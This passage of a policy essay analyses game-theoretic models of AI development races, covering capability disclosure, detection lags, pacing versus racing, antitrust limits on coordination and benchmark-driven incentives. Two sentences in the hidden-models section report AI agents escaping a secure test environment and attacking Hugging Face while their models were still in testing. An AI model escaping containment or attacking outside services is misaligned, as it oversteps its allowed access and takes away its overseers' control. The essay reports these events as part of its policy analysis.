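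If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/2. A team with a capability of 1.8, for example, builds its AI with 90 percent safety. A strong team can be careful because it is probably ahead, while a weak one takes more risk.

Now suppose everyone knows that the capabilities are 1.8 and 1.6. If the leader kept its safety at 0.9, its score would be 0.9, and the other team could beat it with a safety level just under 0.7. That team would much rather have a nearly 70 percent chance of success than lose, so the leader has to cut its safety to stay ahead. The leader is secure only at a safety level of 0.2, the size of its lead, because the other team could then catch up only by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is 80 percent, up from 10 percent when the teams knew less.

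The same knowledge helps when the gap is wide. A leader with a capability of 1.2 that can't see its rival's capability chooses a safety level of 0.6. If it learns that the rival's is only 0.1, it can take every precaution and still win.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Nobody's known | Only their own known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.6 | 0% | 10% | 80% |
| 1.2 and 0.1 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
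| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this example, knowing both capabilities makes the winner less safe in half of all pairs and safer in the other half. Average risk rises because safety has a maximum. A team with a lead of 1 is already completely safe, so a lead of 1.5 adds nothing, and the widest leads lower average risk by less than the narrowest leads raise it. Without the maximum, average risk would be the same whether or not teams knew both capabilities.

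Armstrong and colleagues summarize their result by saying that information is surprisingly dangerous, because risk rises as teams know more about capabilities. Their formulas support a narrower claim, as these further cases show.

| Teams | Enmity e | μ | Nobody's known | Only their own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
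| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

With less enmity and a lower μ, the race is safer when everyone knows everything than when each team knows only its own capability. When μ is 10, full information makes the race more dangerous, and much more so with five teams. A team that can see only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the race is dangerous if the top two teams are close, which is more likely when there are more teams.

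The column where nobody knows anything is the safest throughout, but no law could create that situation. Armstrong and colleagues thought it described AI research in 2013, when people knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Frontier developers now test their own models constantly, so the useful comparison for a transparency mandate is between the last two columns.

### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

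In this model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax that assumption for two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state's performance k is its capability minus its safety level, as before, but the chance that state 1 wins is

e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

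Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If state 1 leads by 0.2, it wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6 and 98 percent when m is 20. Low decisiveness describes early research, where luck matters a lot. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is a new version of an existing one or a project is near completion.

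A close race is more dangerous when decisiveness (m) is higher, because cutting corners then does more to improve a state's chance of winning. The payoffs in the model imply that two states that know they are exactly level each choose a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), up to a maximum of 1, although this formula isn't in the paper. With enmity at 0.9, their safety level is 0.74 when m is 3, 0.37 when m is 6 and 0.19 when m is 12.

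Secrecy is also dangerous, because a state that fears it is behind may gamble even when its rival is no threat. This danger changes more slowly with decisiveness than the danger of public knowledge does. Public knowledge is therefore safer when decisiveness is low, because the benefit of discovering wide gaps outweighs the harm of discovering close races, but the harm is greater than the benefit when decisiveness is high. In the paper's main simulation, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than secrecy once m passes about 6. That threshold depends on the values chosen for μ and enmity, and nobody has measured decisiveness for AI.

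Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the four possible combinations with historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | South Africa's nuclear program: low risk | The race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities public | The space race: high risk | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race is the most instructive of these. In the late 1950s, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid buildup. By 1961, it had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information could have prevented the race. But the United States kept building after learning it was well ahead, and had more than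 1,000 missiles by 1965.

The other cases are also open to dispute. South Africa hid its bombs from much stronger powers rather than from a close competitor, and countries have joined the non-proliferation treaty for many reasons besides knowing they would lose a race. The cases illustrate how the model's forces might work in practice, but they don't test the model.

### What changes for companies

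A company that comes second can still sell its product, so a rival's success usually hurts it less than losing a race for a decisive weapon would hurt a state. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model of Armstrong and colleagues to firms, argues that firms may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because being first may bring only a modest advantage and a disaster may damage the wider economy on which every firm depends. This lower enmity makes the race safer whatever the firms know.

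But a company can lose no more than it owns, so it stands to lose less in a catastrophe than a country does. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that safety falls or stays the same when competitors in a race care less about avoiding disaster.

All AI developers release their models, whether or not they are in front, so the loser's safety can matter as well as the winner's. When Emery-Xu and colleagues include the loser's safety in their model, both sides become more careless, because each bears more of the consequences of the other's choices and fewer of its own. If neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9, and both sides' safety counts equally, each chooses a safety level 45 percent lower than if only the winner's counted, unless it would still have chosen complete safety.

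The state model fixes each side's capability in advance, on the grounds that such races are too short for a country to increase its budget much. But a company that publishes an impressive result can use it to raise money, hire staff and buy more chips. Disclosure may therefore change the gap as well as reveal it, and neither model includes this effect.

### An experiment with safe and unsafe moves

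Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a simple online race, each as a company developing a technology. Each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe move took a company one step forward, and an Unsafe move took it one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the company in front won 100 points.

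A setback could still wipe out the winner's earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe. A winner who played Unsafe half the time therefore faced a risk of 5, 30 or 45 percent.

The researchers preregistered two main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. But participants played Unsafe about equally often at 60 and 90 percent, and their appetite for risk did not predict Unsafe play. Participants in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, seem to have played Unsafe somewhat more often, but the difference is not statistically significant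 in the main regressions.

The remaining results are exploratory. The researchers looked for them after the hypotheses had failed, so they are more likely to reflect chance. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The best predictor of an Unsafe move was an Unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round, which made the odds about 2.4 times as high. That would take someone from playing Unsafe half the time to about 70 percent of the time. The link is weaker in a model that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that model, it narrowly misses statistical significance for participants whose own last move was Safe (p = 0.057).

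The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the odds of an Unsafe move rose by about a third for each step a player was behind. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the model leaves out the player's first-round move. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. Players also got ahead by playing Unsafe, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

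The experiment can't show what a transparency mandate would do, because every participant could always see the opponent's last move, progress and accumulated risk. To test the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to hide this information from some pairs. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. And the participants were individuals playing for about ten rounds, with no engineers who might object, customers who might leave or regulator who might sue.

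This makes it more plausible that people may respond to a rival's visible carelessness by being careless themselves, even when they bear the risk, and to visible care by being careful. A disclosure that shows only how fast a rival is moving could then have a different effect from one that also shows the rival's precautions. Whether companies behave this way is still conjecture.

### Market size and resources

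A race can be dangerous for reasons that have little to do with what the competitors know. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of those resources on speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

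When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose, using invented figures, that every firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, the first firm to succeed safely would gain 60, and the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent. The firm that builds the system first can expect −20, and a firm whose rival builds it first can expect −50. Every firm would be better off if nobody built the system, but each would rather build it than leave it to another. Dziuda makes the same point in UChicago Harris (2026), adding that firms affected by a catastrophe anyway "may as well participate". Publishing accurate capability scores would not remove this incentive.

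Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same critical number. Extra resources can make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because the firms spend some of them on safety, but make it more dangerous when there are many. So a limit on computing power could increase risk in a concentrated industry, and a disclosure rule that drove out small firms, as Perault fears, could make the race safer.

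That last step depends on the model. A year earlier, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. In its model, competitors risk crossing an unknown threshold beyond which none of them survives. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and each additional one makes the group less reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas allow a rough comparison of how disclosure, the number of teams and enmity affect the chance of disaster. With two teams, enmity e = 1 and μ = 2, revealing both teams' capabilities raises that chance from 33 to 42 percent. If capabilities are already public, going from two teams to five raises it from 42 to 67 percent, and halving enmity lowers it from 42 to 23 percent. Disclosure has the smallest effect here. It matters much more when μ is 10, so the ranking isn't general,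 but a regulator that looked only at disclosure could easily miss the larger part of the problem.

Disclosure could still help developers make credible safety commitments. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. Rivals have to be able to check such a commitment, which is different from knowing who is ahead.

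### How close is the race now?

Developers already know a lot about one another's released models because independent testers compare them within days. One tester, Artificial Analysis, combines nine benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. The October scores below come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the November scores come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

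| Company | Best model, October 27 | Best model, November 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra: 57 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 62 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon: 50 | Gemini 4 Carbon: 60 |

In three weeks, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grew from 1 point to 3, and its lead over Google shrank from 8 points to 5. A gap that looks wide enough to ease competition may not last until the next release.

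The gap also depends on the test. In October, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index, with most of the weight on private test sets or answers. It reported that the best model's lead over the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download) had widened from 3 points to 12, though it counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open before the developer had released the weights. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first instead of Fable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. The two lead Epoch's capabilities index, but neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A lead on benchmarks may therefore not carry over to practical work.

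These index points can't be used as Δ in the formulas, since nobody knows how many of them a company could gain by skipping its safety work. But the scores suggest that the leading three are close, and in both models public knowledge does the most harm when rivals are close. If so, the harm has largely happened already, and a law requiring developers to publish test summaries for released models adds little to what rivals know about the gap.

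The value of a small lead is less clear, because customers also care about price. Fable is the most expensive of the 73 models whose cost per task Artificial Analysis compares, while OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matches OpenAI's previous best model at about 15 percent of the cost. A company slightly behind can therefore still win plenty of business. This suggests low decisiveness, which favors openness in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Developers may consider a small lead more decisive if they expect the leader's AI to speed up the leader's own research, because the lead could then grow and become permanent.

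*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) distinguishes a developer's internal capabilities, which are often hidden from rivals, from its deployed ones, which everyone can see. SB 53 keeps developers' summaries on internal use confidential, so competitors don't learn from them how far ahead or behind they are. If a law made internal test results public, a leader that proved to be far ahead would have more room for caution, while companies that proved to be level would have a stronger reason to skimp on safety. Nobody outside the companies knows which of these the results would show.

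## When developers can see whether their rivals have slowed

Several heads of AI companies said in 2026 that they would slow down if their rivals did too. At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was very hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why such coordination is hard.

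In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be needed but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

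In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so seeing a rival stop would give neither a reason to follow. Fudenberg and Koh argue that an AI race has this form only while the danger is low compared with the profit from continuing. Once the danger is high, a company prefers to stop if its rival stops and to continue if its rival continues. Its decision then depends on what it can see of its rival's behavior, which is the strongest argument for transparency between competitors.

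### A race that ends when both companies stop

*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that develop a technology at the same steady speed. Each can stop at any time but can never restart. A company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Advancing the frontier also risks a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. This risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so once both companies have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built. A company that stops alone is still exposed because its rival continues to advance the frontier.

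Suppose one of two companies has already stopped development. If another month of development would permanently raise the other company's profit by 3 percent and carry a 2 percent chance of disaster, that company continues. If the chance of disaster is 4 percent, it stops. Fudenberg and Koh define a ceiling as the point at which this gain and this risk are equal for two equally advanced companies.

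If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the ceiling. A company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, as the only one left in the race, will prefer to stop too. Stopping therefore ends the danger for both, while a company that continues loses more than it gains, so they need no treaty or penalty. The argument also works with more than two companies, because each one that stops knows the rest will see it and reason the same way.

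But the ceiling can be dangerously high. In one of the paper's examples, a company that gets one year ahead takes 73 percent of the market. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a continuous rate of 40 percent a year. When the companies are level, continuing raises a company's profit at a rate of 0.8 a year, of which 0.3 comes from better technology and 0.5 from customers taken from the rival. The ceiling is where the disaster rate reaches 0.8:

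t = ln(0.8/0.2)/0.4 = 3.5 years

By then, the chance that the disaster has already happened is 78 percent. Fudenberg and Koh also prove a lower bound, which in this example is 1.9 years, with a 44 percent chance of disaster. If the two companies could commit to a common stopping date, they would ignore the customers they take from each other and stop after one year, with a 22 percent chance of disaster. So perfect visibility ends the race, though possibly much later than the companies would like.

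### How a detection lag keeps the race going

Now suppose a company learns of a rival's action only after a random delay, called the detection lag, that averages 1/ω years. A company that stops first earns less and less as its rival advances, and it remains exposed to disaster until the rival finds out.

Another of the paper's examples has these values, treating the unit of time as a year:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value per year |
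|---|---|---|
| α | Growth in a company's profit from its own progress | 0.5 |
| β | Fall in its profit from its rival's progress | 0.25 |
| λ | Disaster rate while either company is still developing | 1 |
| r | Discount rate | 0.1 |

If both companies stop now, each gets a payoff worth 10 years of its current profit. If both race forever, each expects 1.18 years' worth, because a disaster will probably come soon. A company that stops while its rival races forever expects 0.74 years' worth.

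Stopping first is better than an endless race if ω is greater than

rα/(λ − α + β) = 0.067

which means an average lag of less than 15 years. With a longer lag, there is an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain, although stopping remains an equilibrium too. With a shorter one, every equilibrium in this example ends with both companies stopping.

The limit is as long as fifteen years because a joint stop is worth so much here. At that lag, a company that stops first still breaks even, although its rival has only a one-in-sixteen chance of finding out before a disaster. The limit is shorter for companies that care less about the future or face less danger. With a discount rate of 0.5 and a disaster rate of 0.6, the same formula gives 1.4 years.

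A short lag in detection creates a milder problem. Each company would rather stop second, because the one that stops later keeps a small lead, so both may continue past the ceiling for a while. Faster detection makes that lead less valuable, so the expected delay in stopping shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

### When companies doubt each other

So far, each company has been sure that its rival would stop if stopping made sense. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be a type that never stops, perhaps because it doesn't believe in the danger. Trust here means the probability a company assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

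Willing companies can stop in two ways. They can both stop on a date they both expect, without waiting for proof, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. In the paper's main case, stopping together takes less trust, which creates three zones:

- With low trust, every equilibrium is an endless race.
- With intermediate trust, there is an equilibrium in which willing companies stop together immediately, and another in which nobody ever stops.
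- With high trust, a company that expects its rival to hold out gains by stopping first. This limits the chance that two willing companies race forever, and the limit falls quickly as trust rises.

Faster detection helps a company that stops first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also means a company loses less if it ignores the common date and keeps racing until it sees proof that its rival has stopped. If every company waits for that proof, none of them will stop.

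The table shows how these incentives change when each company thinks there is an 8.3 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The payoffs, again in years of current profit, follow from the paper's formulas and the values above.

| Average lag | Race forever | Stop on the common date | Wait for proof, then stop | Stop first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | Willing companies may stop together, or race forever |
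| 1 year | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | Endless race |
| 3 months | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | At most a 56% chance that two willing companies race forever |

When it takes four years to see whether rivals have stopped, waiting for proof is so dangerous that a company willing to stop does better by stopping on the agreed date. With a one-year lag, it does better by waiting, so the plan to stop together collapses, and stopping first is still too risky. With a three-month lag, stopping first is better than racing. Lags between about seven months and about 2.3 years are harmful, so a disclosure law that cut the lag from four years to one would make things worse.

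In this example, the reversal happens only if trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. With the higher discount rate and lower disaster rate used above, the range moves to between 65 and 78 percent, so companies that mostly trust each other could face the same problem. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI developers, so lawmakers can't use the model to determine whether a particular improvement in monitoring would help. The model does suggest that a small improvement is riskier than a large one.

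In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compares the problem to nuclear arms control and concludes that companies need to share information about their development and have tools to verify it. A common date is also easier to specify in a model than in practice. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would have developers pause together when tests find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought AI companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the company that runs a test sees the result first, and unless it shares that result quickly, it is in the same position as a company that stops alone.

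### Slowing down instead of stopping

Fudenberg and Koh accept that the ceiling holds only if stopping is permanent, but an AI company that pauses can start training again the next day. A threat to resume could keep a race going past the ceiling or lead both companies to stop well before it.

A company's incentive to stop also depends on whether the technology stays dangerous after development stops. If it does, stopping protects the company only from additional risk. A severe but constant danger then wouldn't end the race, and a company already facing a high risk would have less future profit to protect.

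Fudenberg and Koh deal with both points in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each company now chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety, which includes technical research and institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g, slower than a company's top speed. There is a risk of disaster only while the more advanced company is ahead of safety.

The companies can either race, always moving at top speed, or pace, holding development to a speed that safety work can match. A pacing company that is behind moves at top speed to catch up. A pacing company that is ahead slows or pauses so that safety work and its rival can catch up, unless it is already so far ahead of safety work that waiting isn't worthwhile. Once both companies are level with each other and with safety work, they advance at speed g.

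The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant disaster rate that would make racing from the safety threshold as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | Racing strategy | Pacing strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 | Equilibrium | Companies can't keep pacing |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
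| Above (1 − g)α = 1 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

When both companies slow down, each gives up growth of 0.5, so slowing down together is worthwhile only if it avoids a danger greater than 0.5. A company that slows down alone gives up growth of 1, because its rival keeps gaining on it. If the danger avoided is greater than 1, a company would slow down at least briefly even if its rival never did.

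In the middle region, either pacing or racing can last. With a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each company and racing is worth 0.345. Both would be 16 percent better off pacing, but if both are racing, neither can bring about that outcome by slowing down alone. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because a company gives up less speed by matching it. But racing can remain an equilibrium however close the speed of safety research comes to the companies' top speed.

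### Why hidden internal models matter

Companies can respond only to what they see, so Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, L. A company deploys each new capability L units of time after developing it. Until then, its rival can't see the capability, and the capability doesn't affect profits or risk. Each company paces as long as its rival appears to be pacing, and races forever if it sees that the rival has sped up.

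The question is whether a company gains by secretly racing. Its rival keeps pacing for a time L before noticing, and by then the cheater has built a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can race in response, but it can't close a gap with a company already moving at top speed. With the same values as before and a constant hazard of 0.9, secret racing is worth

(1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9

The first term covers the period before the rival notices, and the second covers the race afterwards. Pacing is worth 0.4.

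| Deployment lag | Value of secret racing | Does pacing last? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | Yes |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | Only just |
| 1 | 0.410 | No |

In one unit of time, a racing company's own progress multiplies its profit by about seven, so the figures don't translate directly into months. With a lag of 1, the cheater ends up with a lead that makes its profit 65 percent higher than in a level race.

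The longest lag at which pacing still holds depends heavily on the hazard. That lag is 0.61 when the hazard is 0.9, but only 0.09 when the hazard is 0.6. Once the hazard reaches 1, pacing holds at any lag, because even undetected racing is too dangerous to be worth it. Below 0.5, pacing fails however quickly companies see each other's models. Transparency about internal models therefore matters most when the hazard is moderate, or when the companies believe it is.

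The formal model leaves out two features of hidden AI models that have opposite effects on the incentive to race in secret. It assumes that a hidden model can't cause a disaster before deployment, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models OpenAI was still testing. This danger gives a company another reason not to race in secret. But a company can also use a hidden model to speed up its own research, so its lead might grow much faster than the formula assumes. Neither paper tests its predictions against data.

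Current disclosure laws do little to shorten this lag. Rivals see nothing until a model is released, and the confidential summaries on internal use cover catastrophic risk, not the speed of development. The laws also give a company no way to prove to its competitors that it has slowed down.

On September 12, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that two of Amodei's main competitors agreed. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it was pausing training for the second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. Rivals had no legal right to check whether it had paused. The leading companies had released stronger models by mid-November, but these didn't show whether anyone had slowed down, because most of the work on them could have been done before the September statements.

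A company could close the gap by committing to reveal its internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside the company, such as METR, could track this progress. The evaluator would have to share some of its findings with rivals, since reporting only to the company or a regulator doesn't shorten the lag between competitors. The evaluator might confirm that the company was keeping to a certain pace without revealing how advanced its models were. This would avoid some of the danger of close rivals learning exactly how close they are.

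### Should rivals be able to use internal models?

A more radical proposal, internal model transparency, would let rivals use a developer's models as well as learn about them. Once a developer deployed a model internally, it would have to give researchers at other developers access to that model. This is meant to weaken the incentive to automate AI research.

A model that is very good at AI research can help its owner improve at everything else, so a company that doesn't build one fears falling behind everywhere. The owner would lose this advantage if rivals could use the same model. Some companies might leave the expensive work of building such models to others and spend their money on something they didn't have to share, such as better training data.

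For example, suppose a research model costs a company 10 to build and would bring in 7 from customers and 6 from doing research faster than rivals, for a net gain of 3. If rivals can use it too, the 6 disappears and the company would lose 3, so it doesn't build the model. But if customers would pay 12 instead of 7, the company still gains 2, so it builds the model and every developer's research speeds up.

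Customers already pay a great deal for coding models, so the second case is quite possible. The proposal's author concedes that developers would still have this reason to build them, and that sharing would probably speed up overall progress at first by bringing weaker companies back into the race. A larger number of serious competitors would also make a slowdown harder to coordinate.

The proposal has advantages over ordinary safety rules. A regulator wouldn't have to decide which models were dangerous, only whether rivals could use the same model as the developer's own staff. Safety researchers at other companies might find problems that the developer had missed. The detection lag would fall almost to zero. But a developer could offer a weakened version or charge an absurd price, and officials would need considerable expertise to notice.

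Sharing access to models goes much further than pacing requires. Companies only need to see how fast their rivals are moving, and an evaluator could confirm that without giving them a better research tool. Sharing access would also give more people barely tested models and remove the lead that might have allowed the front-runner to be careful. It makes most sense if research automation is the main danger and developers build these models mainly to outrun each other. Otherwise, it could cause the faster race it was meant to prevent.

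### Restraint on safety or on price?

Any arrangement that helps rivals hold back together raises an antitrust problem. AI developers could use shared information to keep prices up, as the Danish concrete producers seem to have done. Watching for a rival's secret training runs to keep development safe is much the same as watching for its secret discounts to keep prices high.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The alleged agreement took place largely in public, as Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favorably to the essay the day it appeared.

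The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They argue in their complaint that the companies may not "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also use the July statement as evidence, although it included a request for government help and described the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

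American antitrust law generally distinguishes between rivals that agree to hold back and rivals that merely watch and follow one another. Much of the cooperation in Fudenberg and Koh's models is of the second kind, since each company slows down out of self-interest, given what it sees. But companies may need to talk to move from racing to pacing when both are equilibria, or to settle on a common date for stopping, so antitrust law hinders cooperation most in the cases where talking would help most.

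Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate such discussions or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argue for structuring safety talks differently until Washington leads.

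When pacing is possible, it is also more profitable for the companies than racing, so their enthusiasm for it doesn't prove that it serves the public. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' profits, which leaves out the customers who would wait longer for better products and the people a disaster would harm. If the danger is real, preventing that harm could easily justify the wait, but if the companies exaggerate the danger, customers lose and get nothing in return.

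Limiting what companies share would reduce the risk but not remove it. Developers can compare test results and the timing of large training runs without discussing prices, customers or future products. But speed of development is a large part of what AI companies compete on, so an agreement about speed can never be only about safety. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask Congress for rules or for an exemption. If a law required every developer to disclose its pace, developers could see whether their rivals had slowed and would not need to exchange that information privately, though any slowdown would still have to begin without an agreement.

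## Published test scores as targets

Developers learn little from disclosure laws about how fast their rivals are moving, but more about how rivals' models perform in tests. Once customers and investors can compare test scores, a developer has a reason to work on whatever raises its own. This could help or harm safety, depending on what the tests cover and how easily a developer can raise a score without improving its model.

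### Why effort follows the score

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Their examples include a plan to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a teacher who had gone further and given her students the answers.

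In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides her time between two tasks and finds an hour on either equally tiring. She will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how she divides it, so she follows her employer's wishes. If the employer starts paying a bonus for results on the task it can measure, an hour on that task earns her more than an hour on the other, so she drops the other completely. When the neglected task is essential, the employer does best by paying a fixed wage with no bonus.

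The conflict between measured and unmeasured tasks is weaker if work on one makes the other easier, because rewarding the measured task can then help the unmeasured one. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably might make it both more useful and safer.

No one pays AI developers under a contract like this, but customers and investors who favor high scores can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer has 100 researchers to divide between capability and safety. Its benefit from each kind of work is a weight multiplied by the square root of the number of people doing it, so each extra person adds less than the one before. Before anyone publishes scores, customers learn how capable and safe the model is only by using it, and each weight is 1. The developer does best by dividing its staff in proportion to the squares of the weights, which puts 50 people on each task.

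Now suppose a tester publishes a capability score, which raises the weight on capability to 2. The squares of the weights become 4 and 1, so the developer puts 80 people on capability and leaves 20 on safety. Safety work is as valuable to the developer as before, but the people doing it could earn the company more by working on capability.

If the tester also publishes a safety score that matters just as much to customers, both weights are 2 and the developer goes back to 50 people on each task. If the safety score matters less to customers and raises the weight on safety only to 1.5, the developer puts 36 people on safety and 64 on the other task.

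Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage has no practical equivalent here, because independent testers will keep publishing capability scores whatever the law requires. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer can do this by setting up a safety team whose pay doesn't depend on benchmarks, but the developer's managers still have to decide how large that team is.

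### Surgeons' report cards

Heart surgeons faced this kind of incentive when New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery. New York published each hospital's rate from December 1990 and each surgeon's from 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but only with the data they had, so a surgeon who knew more about a patient could improve a rating by turning away people who seemed likely to die as well as by operating better.

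*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in these two states with changes elsewhere. Earlier studies had looked mainly at patients who had the operation, but surgeons choose those patients. Dranove and colleagues also followed about 1.8 million elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack, so the report cards shouldn't have changed the mix of patients in this group. The researchers measured how ill patients were by their hospital spending and days in hospital during the previous year.

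By these measures, bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5 percent less ill relative to those in other states, while heart attack patients did not become healthier. A heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 13.1 percent. The whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients became less likely to have angioplasty, an alternative that widens a blocked artery with a balloon.

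The table shows the estimated changes in outcomes within a year. "Sicker" patients are those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack.

| Patients | Outcome | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients | Death | −1.0 to −1.2 |
| All heart attack patients | Death | +0.45 (at most weakly significant) |
| Sicker heart attack patients | Return to hospital with heart failure | about +2.1 |
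| Sicker heart attack patients | Return to hospital with another heart attack | about +0.4 |
| Healthier heart attack patients | Return to hospital with heart failure | about −0.2 |

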